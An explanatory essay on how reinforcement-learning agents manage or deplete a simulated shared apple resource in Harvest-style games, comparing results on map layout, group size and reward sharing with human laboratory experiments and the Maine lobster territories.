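# When learning agents learn to manage a commons: locality, group size, scarcity, repetition and transfer

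## Shared resources, learning agents and what counts as a norm

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that is hard to keep people from using, and each unit one user takes leaves less for the others. Fisheries, pastures, groundwater basins and irrigation canals are the usual examples. Researchers have built small simulations of such resources in which artificial agents learn by trial and error to collect as much as they can. The agents sometimes deplete the resource and sometimes sustain it until the simulation ends. The question is which features of the environment determine the outcome, and whether agents that sustain a resource have learned anything like the norms people follow to look after theirs.

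Economists who model a commons as a game between self-interested users generally expect the users to ruin it, yet some human communities do not. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported that isolated, anonymous people in the laboratory do overharvest. But just letting them talk reduces overharvesting and raises their joint earnings, contrary to game-theoretic predictions.

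In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out that most laboratory work gives participants a single decision, how much to take. In newer experiments, people steer a figure around a screen on which the resource regrows in some places and dies out in others. The ordinary methods of game theory can't predict what happens in games this complicated, so Perolat and colleagues put learning agents into a commons of this kind and watched what they did.

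### Stock, flow and the argument for ruin

The stock of a renewable resource is what remains unharvested, and the flow is what regrows from it and can be taken. Ostrom (1990), in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, says that average withdrawal must not exceed average replenishment if the resource is to last. She also distinguishes a commons from a public good such as a weather forecast. It is hard to keep people from using either, but fish caught by one boat are no longer available to others, whereas many people can use the same forecast.

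The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the classic argument that people will ruin an open commons. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) imagines a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from the extra grazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1, perhaps a tenth if there are ten of them. He therefore gains by adding the animal, and then the next one, and the same is true for every other herdsman.

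Hardin took the scenario from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist. According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Lloyd asked in 1832 why the cattle on a common were so stunted and its grass so bare compared with the enclosed fields next to it. The comparison is useful because the fields differ in who bears the harm from overgrazing.

General overuse is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user gains by changing their choice alone. A user who understands the problem and holds back loses part of the harvest and still suffers the damage that the others do. This conclusion depends on the models' assumptions, however. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* describes the conventional models as having one type of resource unit in predictable supply, and users with identical assets, skills and outlook. The models also tend to assume that users know how the resource works. Ostrom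 thought this unrealistic in her 1990 chapter, because farmers and fishers often do not know how their own restraint will affect the yield. She considered it reasonable to assume only that they learn a good deal by trial and error.

### How a learning agent works

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In the textbook account given in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the agent must explore because it starts without knowing which actions bring reward.

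In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, each agent sees a coloured picture of the squares around it, up to 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a beam at other agents. Agents are rewarded only for collecting apples. They learn by Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action, given the current picture. After every step, the learning procedure compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the highest estimate for the new situation, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The agents act at random early in training. By the end, they take a random action about one time in ten and otherwise choose the action with the highest estimate.

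The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a larger γ gives later rewards more weight relative to immediate ones. Perolat and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so an apple 10 steps away counts for about 0.90 of an apple now, one 100 steps away for about 0.37, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01.

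Most of the agents in this literature are independent learners, meaning that each learns only from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. To such an agent, a rival is a red square whose movements affect what happens next, much as the regrowth of apples does. The agent does not reason about what the rival wants or is learning. Because the rivals are learning too, the environment each agent faces keeps changing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) treats this way of learning as a kind of bounded rationality and compares it with habit in animals.

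Hardin's herdsman reasons that overuse benefits him, but a learning agent has to discover overuse, and the skills it requires, by trial and error. It may also fail to discover that restraint would have brought a higher reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, list this second failure among the main obstacles to cooperation. The agent gets the apple at once but the damage appears much later, so learning to link the two is error-prone.

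### When a game counts as a social dilemma

The standard starting point is a game for two players who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. It has four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when

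- R > P, so that both cooperating beats both defecting;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to defect. If T > R, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the motive is greed. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better to defect as well, and the motive is fear. Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0, in the version Leibo and colleagues use) involves only greed. Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) involves only fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) involves both.

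A fisher follows a way of fishing over many days rather than making a single choice to cooperate or defect, and that way of fishing can be more or less cooperative. A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which policies that benefit the individual leave the group worse off. To test whether a game is one, Leibo and colleagues compute the same four payoffs from whole policies. They train agents, sort the resulting policies into cooperative and defecting by some measure of conduct, such as how often an agent fires its beam, play the policies against each other, and average the long-run returns. If the averages satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The researchers choose the cut-offs, and some policies fall between them, so the result depends somewhat on which policies they call cooperative.

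A table of every combination of choices becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Hughes and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, which plots the payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. The table below gives an invented example for five harvesters.

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if you cooperate | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
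| Payoff if you defect | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

Each column shows one player's payoffs from cooperating and defecting, given what the others do. Defecting gives the higher payoff in every column. The left-hand column shows fear (a defector gets 4 rather than 2 when nobody else cooperates), and the right-hand column shows greed (a defector gets 20 rather than 14 when everybody else cooperates). The only Nash equilibrium is for all five to defect, which gives them 4 each and a total of 20, compared with 14 each and a total of 70 if they all cooperate. A single defector in a group of cooperators gains 6, but each of the other four drops from 14 to 11, so the group loses 6 overall.

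Suppose instead that the defector's row ran 4, 8, 9, 10, 10. Fear remains in the left-hand column, but greed disappears, because a player surrounded by cooperators now earns 14 by joining them and only 10 by defecting. A player does better by cooperating once three others do. The group then needs only enough confidence in one another to get started, without the change in payoffs that the group in the table needs.

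Hughes and colleagues drew such a diagram for a simulated commons by altering the game so that some agents could not gather apples from thinly stocked areas, which forced those agents to cooperate. They then compared these agents' returns with those of unrestricted agents, and the curves confirmed that the commons was a dilemma. They call a dilemma *intertemporal* if, over a short enough horizon, the policy with the highest return is always a defecting one.

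### The Harvest regrowth rule

The simulated commons in question is Harvest, the name for a family of grid-world games in which apples regrow faster the more apples are left nearby. The version of Perolat and colleagues has a simple rule. Apples grow only at certain sites. At each step, the chance that an apple returns to an empty site depends on how many apples are standing within a radius of 2 squares:

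- no apples nearby: 0
- one or two: 0.01
- three or four: 0.05
- more than four: 0.1

If an apple has probability *p* of regrowing at each step and the number of apples nearby stays the same, regrowth takes 1/*p* steps on average. This is 10 steps when apples are plentiful nearby, 20 when there are three or four, and 100 when there are only one or two. With none nearby, the apple never regrows. An episode, one run of the game from its starting state to its reset, lasts 1,000 steps, and a patch that has lost all its apples stays empty until the reset.

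This example uses a patch of eight sites and assumes, for simplicity, that every site is a neighbour of all the others. The last column gives the flow for the whole patch, which is the number of empty sites multiplied by the chance for each.

| Apples standing | Chance per empty site | Mean wait (steps) | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no empty sites | – | 0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 |
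| 6 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | for ever | 0 |

Taking the first three apples opens up sites without slowing regrowth at any one site, so the patch is most productive with five apples left. Taking a fourth cuts the patch's regrowth rate by a third. Taking a fifth raises it slightly, because there is one more empty site and each site's chance of regrowth is unchanged, but taking a sixth cuts it to about a quarter of what it was. Taking the last apple earns one unit of reward and leaves everyone with nothing to harvest for the rest of the episode. A group that holds the patch at five apples collects about 300 over 1,000 steps, compared with eight for a group that strips it at once.

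The arithmetic also shows why the number of agents matters. With γ at 0.99, a patch held at five apples regrows 0.3 apples per step, and the discounted sum of that future regrowth is about 30 apples. The five standing apples are worth at most 5, so a lone owner does better to leave them. If twelve agents, the number in several of the experiments, share the regrowth equally, each one's portion is worth only about 2.5, and an agent that can grab all five apples does better to grab them. Even the 2.5 is generous, because it assumes that the other eleven would have held back. If agents are less patient, with γ at 0.9, the patch's entire future regrowth is worth only 2.7 apples, and even a lone owner does better to strip it.

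The real game is more complicated than this patch. Agents take time to walk, and regrowth at each site depends only on the apples within two squares of it. A bare spot can therefore refill from its edges while a corner of the map permanently stops growing apples. The layout of the map matters so much because agents can damage one place without harming another.

### Four measures of how a group is doing

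When there is only one agent, its score is an adequate summary. In a group, every agent can get better at harvesting while every agent's returns fall, so Perolat and colleagues track four quantities for the group.

*Efficiency* is the total reward of all agents divided by the number of steps in the episode.

*Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With four agents, equality is 1 if each collects 10 apples and 0.25 if one collects all 40.

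*Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Agents that harvest steadily through a 1,000-step episode score about 500, while those that take everything in the first 100 steps score about 50.

*Peace* is the average number of agents in play, so it is 12 in a group of twelve that never hit each other with their beams. An agent hit by a beam leaves the game for 25 steps, which lowers peace. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the target can't harvest while it is out, and the shooter has spent time aiming.

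These measures are sensible, but "sustainability" is too strong a name for the third. The score depends on *when* agents collect apples and ignores how many they collect, so an agent that finds a single apple at step 900 scores very well. A high score also doesn't show why the apples lasted. The agents may have held back, but they may also have been bad at finding apples, too few to deplete them, or occupied with shooting one another.

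### Three tests for a norm

These explanations matter because much of the interest in the simulations comes from comparing them with human norms. A norm is usually defined as more than a regularity in behaviour. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines social norms as patterns of group behaviour that rest on decentralised sanctioning, in which members approve and disapprove of one another's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) adds that people who adopt a norm use it both to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's. Ostrom's 1990 chapter instead emphasises the value people attach to actions apart from their immediate consequences. Some philosophers define norms by shared expectations and hold that sanctions often accompany them.

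This dispute is better settled by looking at behaviour, since there is no realistic prospect of finding guilt in a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Not every theory of norms requires explicit internal rules, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colombo proposes that reinforcement-learning systems in the brain represent norms implicitly, as stored maps of what different environments reward. The comparisons that follow use three behavioural tests, which were assembled for this purpose and are not a standard definition in the field.

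**Do the agents show restraint?** Restraint means leaving units unharvested that one could take now. An agent that has not yet learned to collect apples also leaves them unharvested, so the telling evidence is selective harvesting, where the agent takes apples where they are plentiful and leaves them where they are sparse. Hughes and colleagues imposed this pattern on their forced cooperators. The test is whether agents develop it without being forced to.

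A sanction is an act by which one agent punishes or rewards another for its conduct. Vinitsky and colleagues limit the term to events that all players recognise as approval or disapproval, such as an angry honk in traffic, and note that not every harmful act qualifies. An agent that shoots a rival to get at the apples behind it is competing. Shooting counts as sanctioning overuse only if it depends on what the target has done, so an agent that has just emptied a patch with few apples should be more likely to be shot than one that left it alone. Even then, the content of the norm needs checking, because groups can enforce useless or harmful rules as readily as good ones.

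**Does the pattern persist in a new place or with new partners?** A policy maps observations to actions, so what looks like restraint in harvesting may be a habit of turning left at a particular wall, or a response to one neighbour that shoots. Moving the agents to a new map or giving them new partners separates these possibilities. This is the most disputable of the tests because human norms are often local. A village with strict rules about its own lake may have none about the next one. Failure to transfer is therefore stronger evidence against a general norm of restraint than against a local custom.

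A resource may be sustained even when none of these tests is met. In the 2017 experiment, the apples eventually kept growing throughout the episode, largely because agents tagged one another so often that fewer agents were left to harvest.

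## Locality: open ground, walls and territories

Most later work on Harvest builds on a 2017 experiment by Perolat and colleagues, who first placed one learner alone on a small map where an agent moving at random will sometimes take every apple. A lone agent can ruin its own supply, but it can always do better by sparing some apples, because it gets whatever grows back. The learner's returns rose steadily with training, and it ended up following a nearly optimal route around the map without using up the apples.

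So when several of these learners ruin a commons, the reason can't simply be that their learning method is too short-sighted for them to learn restraint. But one agent on a small map is the easiest case, because no other agent's harvesting obscures the effects of its own.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

For the group experiment, Perolat and colleagues used a larger map with no internal walls. They designed it so that one agent could not deplete it alone, but several harvesting at once easily could. The group went through three phases.

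For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents at first moved at random and collected the apples they came across, and the group's total harvest was already close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for places with more apples. They also learned to stop using the beam, since hitting a rival gained them nothing while there were enough apples for everyone. Sustainability was already declining during this phase because the agents were getting better at harvesting.

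Around episode 900, the slow decline became a collapse. Every agent harvested as fast as it could, and the apples had no time to regrow. This resembles the overgrazing of Hardin's pasture, except that the apples were plentiful until the agents learned to harvest efficiently. At the worst point, the map was bare about 500 steps into each episode and stayed bare until the reset. The agents were collecting fewer than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

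The recovery began around episode 1,500. Once apples were scarce, agents discovered that hitting a rival let them take apples the rival would otherwise have taken. They then began hitting rivals when apples were less scarce, and eventually when apples were fairly abundant. Peace fell steadily, while the total harvest and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. By then the stock lasted the whole episode.

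### Why the apples came back

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a fall in the number of active harvesters. A hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so 40 hits in a 1,000-step episode reduce the average number of active agents by one. In a group of twelve, 160 hits (about one every six steps) would leave an average of eight agents active. Even if those eight harvested as greedily as before, the pressure on the apples would fall by a third.

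The researchers also trained a group with the beam disabled. Its final sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Like the agents with the beam, they experienced this kind of collapse and had the chance to learn restraint from it, but they didn't learn enough to preserve the apples.

In this comparison, disabling the beam keeps all the agents in play but also removes the risk of being shot, so either change could explain the difference. An agent that has learned to avoid a dangerous patch will leave apples there and may look restrained when it is only staying out of range. A useful control would remove agents at random for 25 steps at a time, as often as the beam did, without any shooting. If the apples lasted equally well, the fall in the number of active agents would be enough to explain the difference. Perolat and colleagues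 did not run this control or measure whether agents spared apples in thin patches.

Their explanation is still the most plausible. The harvest recovered as peacefulness declined, and agents began shooting to get more apples. There is no sign that they targeted rivals who had overharvested, so the shooting doesn't count as a sanction.

### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues next asked what would happen if an agent could keep others away from part of the map. They gave the beam to only one agent in a group of twelve. In repeated runs, this agent learned to hold a territory by shooting at agents that entered it. It roamed over a smaller area than the other eleven agents did, measured by the variance of each agent's position, and collected more apples per episode.

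The armed agent also generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents depleted the rest of the map, which was most of it. This is much better evidence of restraint than the recovery on open ground, because the armed agent was competent, had apples within reach and left enough of them to regrow.

An agent that drives the others off has the same reason to hold back as a lone agent, because it keeps most of the regrowth. Economists call a resource with one exclusive user a private good.

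However, the researchers had to remove the beam from eleven of the twelve agents to get this result. When every agent on the open map had a beam, shooting was widespread, and Perolat and colleagues do not report that the agents divided the map into twelve neighbouring territories.

### Walls and entrances

Walls can help agents keep others out even when no agent has a special advantage, because a single doorway is easier to guard than open ground. Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and built four maps that varied how easily agents could exclude one another.

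- On the basic map, walls divided the ground into regions with one entrance each.
- An unequal version also had single entrances, but the apples in its top left region stood closer together and therefore regrew faster.
- A porous version had two additional entrances to each region.
- The last map had no internal walls.

The basic, porous and wall-free maps had the same number of apples in the same places, so differences between them should come from the walls.

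Rewards became more unequal when agents could more easily keep others out. On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn how to do this could take most of the rewards for a long time. The researchers tracked the rewards of the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up with it on the basic map but never did on the unequal map, presumably because the early leader held the best territory. On the porous and wall-free maps, learning first gave no such advantage.

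The reported comparison of the four maps measures how evenly the agents shared the apples. It does not show that walls increased the total harvest. The evidence that agents conserve ground they control comes mainly from the experiment with one armed agent. A group could therefore divide its commons into well-kept territories and still leave most of its members with very little.

### The incentive to shoot

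To work out the agents' incentives, Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for groups with different mixtures of taggers, whose policies use the beam, and non-taggers.

With policies from late in training (after 3,000 episodes), taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture. Tagging is therefore the dominant choice, and the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to tag. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers, so the equilibrium leaves the group worse off than it could be.

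The best mixture still includes some taggers. If nobody shoots, all the agents are free to harvest and they strip the map, but if everybody shoots, they spend time aiming and keep too many of one another out of play. A moderate amount of shooting helps the group by reducing the number of agents harvesting, but each agent has a reason to shoot even when the group doesn't need more of it. Agents in this game could therefore benefit from norms limiting both shooting and harvesting.

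In the diagram from early training, after 500 episodes, replacing another player's tagging policy with a non-tagging one lowered returns for taggers and non-taggers alike, which fits the idea that an additional active harvester leaves less for everyone. In the late diagram, however, once there were more than five non-taggers, adding another helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers, probably because taggers can push the newcomer aside while non-taggers have to compete with it.

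### Regrowth, access and observation

The word "local" can refer to three separate features of these games, and it helps to keep them apart.

The Harvest regrowth rule produces *local regrowth*, so an agent that spares apples in one corner of the map can find more there later. In a lake where the fish mix freely, by contrast, sparing a fish in one bay raises the stock everywhere. Local regrowth keeps the benefits of restraint in one place, but it does not determine who collects them. The agents stripped the open map even though it had local regrowth.

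*Local access*, which determines who collects, depends on walls, distances and whether agents can drive one another away. In the experiment with one armed agent, all twelve agents had the same regrowth rule and the same kind of view, but only the armed agent, which could control access, conserved its ground. This suggests that local regrowth supports restraint mainly when an agent that holds back can also keep others from taking what it has spared.

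*Local observation* means that agents see only their surroundings. Agents in the 2017 game could not see the whole stock or who had emptied a patch outside their view. This might make a commons harder to manage, because agents can't tell that it is failing. It might also protect some apples, because agents may not find every patch. None of the Harvest experiments discussed here varied the agents' view while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show which effect is larger. Agents in Harvest also have no channel for talking to each other. In a laboratory experiment with people, Janssen, Lee and Tyson found that restricting communication had a more significant effect on how well groups did than restricting what participants could see of the resource and of each other.

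### Open, closed and partnership maps

Later researchers turned the 2017 maps into standard tests. Melting Pot, a suite of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, includes three versions of Harvest. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt all three in *SocialJax* to run much faster on graphics processors. *Open* has walls only around its edge. *Closed* has two rooms, each with several patches of apples and a single entrance, so one agent can guard a room. *Partnership* also has two rooms, but each has two entrances, so two agents must work together to guard a room.

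Melting Pot and SocialJax have different map layouts. Agents in Melting Pot see an image of the 11-by-11 grid of squares around them, while agents in SocialJax receive the contents of the squares as numbers. Guo and colleagues caution that they can't directly compare their results with Melting Pot's published scores because the code behind those scores is not public.

SocialJax uses seven agents and a harsher regrowth rule than the 2017 game. At each step, an empty site has a 0.025 chance of regrowing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one. The average waits are therefore 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. An episode of the 2017 game lasts 1,000 steps, so reducing a patch to one apple is nearly as bad as emptying it.

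Guo and colleagues trained agents that were rewarded only for the apples they collected, then repeated the training with agents that shared some of their rewards. The weight in the table below is how much reward an agent gets for another agent's apple, relative to one of its own. At a weight of 0.25, each of the seven agents keeps 40% of its reward and gives 10% to each of the others. At a weight of 1, an agent gets the same reward for an apple whoever collects it. The scores are mean returns.

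| Weight on another agent's apple | Open | Closed | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own apples only) | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (all apples count equally) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

Walls barely helped selfish agents, whose scores were almost the same on all three maps. These agents left an average of only one or two apples unharvested. Agents trained on a fully common reward left about 18 on the two maps with rooms and about 24 on the open map.

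The walls made a large difference once agents' rewards were partly shared. At a weight of 0.25, the score more than doubled in the closed rooms and nearly doubled in the partnership rooms, but it hardly changed on open ground. The closed and partnership maps came within 5% of their best scores at a weight of 0.75, while the open map needed a fully common reward. Guo and colleagues conclude that restraint is harder to achieve without divisions in the space. The open map had the highest score under a common reward, but the layouts differ, so comparing how quickly each map's score rises with the weight is safer than comparing their highest scores.

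To see how much damage a selfish agent could do, the researchers mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their own rewards. On the open map, one selfish agent severely reduced everyone else's returns because it took the last apples in patches that the others were sparing. The closed map could withstand one selfish agent but not several. After emptying one room, a single selfish agent had to leave and find the entrance to the other, so the walls protected the apples by slowing it down, even if no one was guarding the entrance.

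All three maps showed fear without greed, which makes these versions of Harvest more like a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least for the two kinds of policy that Guo and colleagues compared. A group of cooperators has no reason to change, but training selfish learners on their own rewards did not lead them to cooperate.

This result is more pessimistic than that of the 2017 experiment, in which selfish agents eventually brought the apples back. Apples regrow much more slowly in SocialJax, and an agent hit by a beam respawns, whereas in the 2017 game it sat out for 25 steps. If the 2017 recovery depended on keeping agents out of play, both changes should make it harder to repeat. The agents also use a different learning algorithm, and in the main results they all share one neural network. Sharing a network might make it hard for one agent to specialise as a guard, but separate networks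 gave nearly identical learning curves. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Still, selfish learners evidently cannot be relied on to restore the apples, even on a map with rooms to defend.

Leaving more apples doesn't always raise the return, either. Guo and colleagues also tried rewarding agents when others got a larger share than they did. On the open map, these agents left about 38 apples standing on average, more than any other group, but their return was only about 255. Some left even apples that no other agent was going to take.

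### Pools that overlap

Walls divide a commons into separate parts, but many local resources overlap. A farmer may share a well with some neighbours and a grazing area with others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) models this overlap with a network of 50 individuals. Each individual shares its own resource pool with its direct neighbours and also takes part in each of theirs, so an individual with four neighbours takes part in five pools.

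The dilemma here is whether to contribute to the pools, rather than whether to leave apples unpicked as in Harvest. Cooperators contribute to all their pools, defectors contribute nothing, and the contents of each pool grow by half, up to a limit, before the members divide them. The individuals imitate one another instead of using reinforcement learning. At each step, each one looks at a random neighbour and may copy its behaviour, with a higher probability if the neighbour is earning more.

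An example using the model's standard settings shows why the rule for dividing a pool matters. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and 20 units, and everyone cooperates. Each individual contributes 12.5 units, or 2.5 to each of its five pools. The pools return 18.75 units to each, for a gain of 6.25. If one individual defects and the pools are divided equally, it contributes nothing and receives 15. Its neighbours see it earning more than twice as much as they do and copy it. Oin and colleagues found that both cooperation and resources fell almost to zero under equal division.

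Dividing the pools in proportion to contributions stops this free-riding, because a defector gets nothing. But it can also leave defectors with too few resources to start cooperating. Individuals use up resources at every step, and one with four neighbours needs at least five units to cooperate. In the example, a defector starting with 20 units falls below five after four steps and can never contribute again. In the simulations, only about half the population ended up cooperating under this rule, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65.

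Oin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a central planner to decide how to divide each pool. On networks with a few very well-connected members, the planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. It reached 90% cooperation in seven of eight training runs when it began by imitating simple rules, including one that shifted between equal and proportional division according to the state of the pool. In eight runs without example rules, it never reached 90%.

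The researchers also simplified what the planner had learned into a readable rule, which depends on how many neighbours the individual at the centre of each pool has. If that individual has few neighbours, the rule sometimes lets them keep more for themselves. If they have a moderate number, it mostly rewards contributions. If they are among the best connected, it divides the pool more equally when the local group is rich. The simplified rule sustained cooperation on new networks more reliably than the planner did, over a period 100 times as long as a training episode.

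In a network like this, dividing each pool fairly does not make the whole population equal, because well-connected individuals draw from more pools. The pools collapsed under equal division even though they were local, and nobody could protect a pool by excluding free-riders. A planner that observed the whole network eventually found a solution, but independent learners in Harvest have no such planner.

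### People on open ground and on plots

People had played a game much like Harvest before the 2017 agents did. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), 165 students in groups of five moved figures around a shared field of tokens, each worth one cent. An empty square was more likely to refill when more of the eight squares around it held tokens. The students could not talk to one another.

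All 33 groups depleted the field in the first round, after 82 seconds on average, and then had nothing to collect for several minutes. Each student collected about 180 tokens. Janssen and colleagues estimate that each could have collected roughly 540 by harvesting steadily. Groups collected more when their members' shares varied more, largely because some students in these groups moved slowly, which gave the tokens time to regrow. Similarly, in the agents' first 900 episodes, the resource lasted because some agents were not very good at collecting it.

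In the second round, some groups divided the field into five plots, one for each student. The students could still take tokens from other plots, but the computer caught them 10% of the time and fined them. In 20 of the groups, students could pay 50 tokens to support this rule, and it came into force in the nine groups where a majority paid. Those groups collected 278 tokens per person, compared with 178 in groups that voted but kept open access, and their tokens lasted 290 seconds instead of 86. Groups that had the plots imposed on them did about as well.

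The plots helped a great deal, but few students managed theirs well enough to approach the estimated best harvest of 660 tokens. Students stole about 16 tokens each on average, mostly from just across a border. They stole more when the neighbouring plot held more tokens, and did not particularly target those who had stolen from them. Much of the theft therefore looks like opportunism rather than retaliation.

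In the third round, every group returned to open access. The groups that had chosen plots collected 1,002 tokens, up from 892 in their first round, and took 138 seconds to empty the field instead of 81. Some restraint therefore outlasted the property rule, but most of the improvement disappeared. Those who had voted for plots still harvested fairly slowly, and those who had voted against them benefited by taking larger shares. Groups that had played under open access throughout did not improve with experience.

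Groups allowed to talk did better even without a formal property rule. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), the resource remained open access in all three rounds. (TURFs are territorial use rights in fisheries.) Groups that could not communicate depleted the resource quickly in every round. Groups that talked face to face informally agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. Participants who had already used private plots in an earlier experiment made effective rules sooner, but they tended to copy the arrangement they knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well and invented a wider variety of rules.

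Perolat and colleagues cite these laboratory territories as a parallel to those of their agents, and they suggest that trial and error, without advanced cognition, may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. The parallel is real but limited, because the students who created their own territories did so by agreement, while the agent that created one did so by shooting eleven rivals that couldn't shoot back. The students in the first experiment also had only three rounds to learn, compared with thousands of episodes for the agents, so we can't tell from these studies which of them learns better from experience.

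People may also object to the inequality that territories create. In a field experiment in southern Namibia, Vollan et al. found that collective property rights raised economic returns and benefited the resource in the short run. But the rights were unequally distributed, and when enforcement was imperfect, resentment of this inequality eroded the gains over time. A substantial fraction of participants destroyed other people's grazing areas at a cost to themselves. The agents in the 2017 experiment are rewarded only for their own apples, so they have no comparable reason to respond to the inequality when one of them takes the best room.

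### Lobster territories: property or norm?

The lobster fishery of Maine, in the north-eastern United States, is the best-known case of territories that users created and defended themselves. *Capturing the Commons*, a study of changes in these territories, reports that a fisherman needs both a state licence and admission to a harbour gang, the group that fishes from a particular harbour. Members may fish only in their gang's traditional territory. If someone repeatedly sets traps in another gang's territory, members of that gang secretly destroy the intruder's gear. The state did not recognise the traditional territories, and destroying gear to defend them is illegal.

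Acheson and Gardner (2005), in *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, use game theory to explain how this system passed through three stages over the past century. In their model, fishermen decide whether to defend their own lines and whether to invade those of others. These decisions depend on boats and other technology, transport costs, ecological changes, law enforcement and how well each side can organise a group to fight. Perolat and colleagues found something similar when they changed the number of doorways. In both cases, the pattern of territories depends on how hard it is to keep others out.

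The armed agent's territory in Harvest is best described as private property held by force. The agent shows restraint inside its boundary, but for its own benefit, and no other agent helps to uphold the boundary. The armed agent shoots to keep others out, whether they would have harvested carefully or taken the last apple.

The Maine territories are different because they belong to groups of fishermen, called gangs. Many fishermen still share the lobsters within a territory, so it remains a commons for them. Members of a gang also share a norm about where people may fish, and they punish those who violate it. But that norm governs who may fish, so a gang could enforce it strictly against outsiders and still overfish its own waters.

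Acheson's book *Capturing the Commons* reports that catches in the Maine lobster fishery have been stable since the Second World War and have reached record highs since the late 1980s, and it credits this partly to the industry's own rules. It is harder to tell how much the territories contributed, because the industry also has rules on how people may fish. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* finds that territoriality probably spread through competition between harbour gangs, while some conservation practices probably spread at other levels, from individual fishermen to whole regions.

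The study of changing territories, however, finds that boundaries usually moved because of conflicts over access to lobsters, with conservation a secondary concern. It also finds that people in these disputes constructed "traditional" boundaries that gave them more of the good fishing ground. But securing access and conserving lobsters sometimes went together. Islanders on Swans Island and Monhegan persuaded the state to create special conservation zones around their islands, in 1984 and 1995 respectively. They accepted much stricter fishing rules than applied elsewhere in Maine, and in return state wardens kept out fishermen from other harbours.

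## Group size: how many agents share the resource

The walls in Harvest protect apples partly by limiting how many agents can reach them. Researchers have also varied the number of agents directly and found that larger groups of selfish learners tend to deplete a resource more readily. Like Hardin's herdsman, each member of a large group bears only a small part of the damage from its own overuse. Each agent also has more difficulty learning the effect of its own restraint.

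### Dividing the damage

Suppose that taking one extra unit now leaves the group with D fewer units later. If N users share that loss equally, the user who took the unit gains 1 and loses D/N, so that user has a net gain whenever N is greater than D.

If catching one extra fish from a lake today means six fewer fish later, a sole owner who takes it gains one fish and loses six. With three users sharing the loss equally, the one who takes it loses two, for a net loss of one. With ten users, the one who takes it loses only 0.6 and comes out 0.4 ahead. But if all ten take an extra fish, each gains one and loses six, so each ends up five fish worse off than if nobody had done it.

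The agent's choice depends on the discounted value of D. If the six fish would have come ten steps later and the agent's discount factor is 0.9, they are worth only about 2.1 fish now, so the agent gains from overfishing in a group of three or more. At a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth about 5.4 fish, so the agent gains only in a group of six or more.

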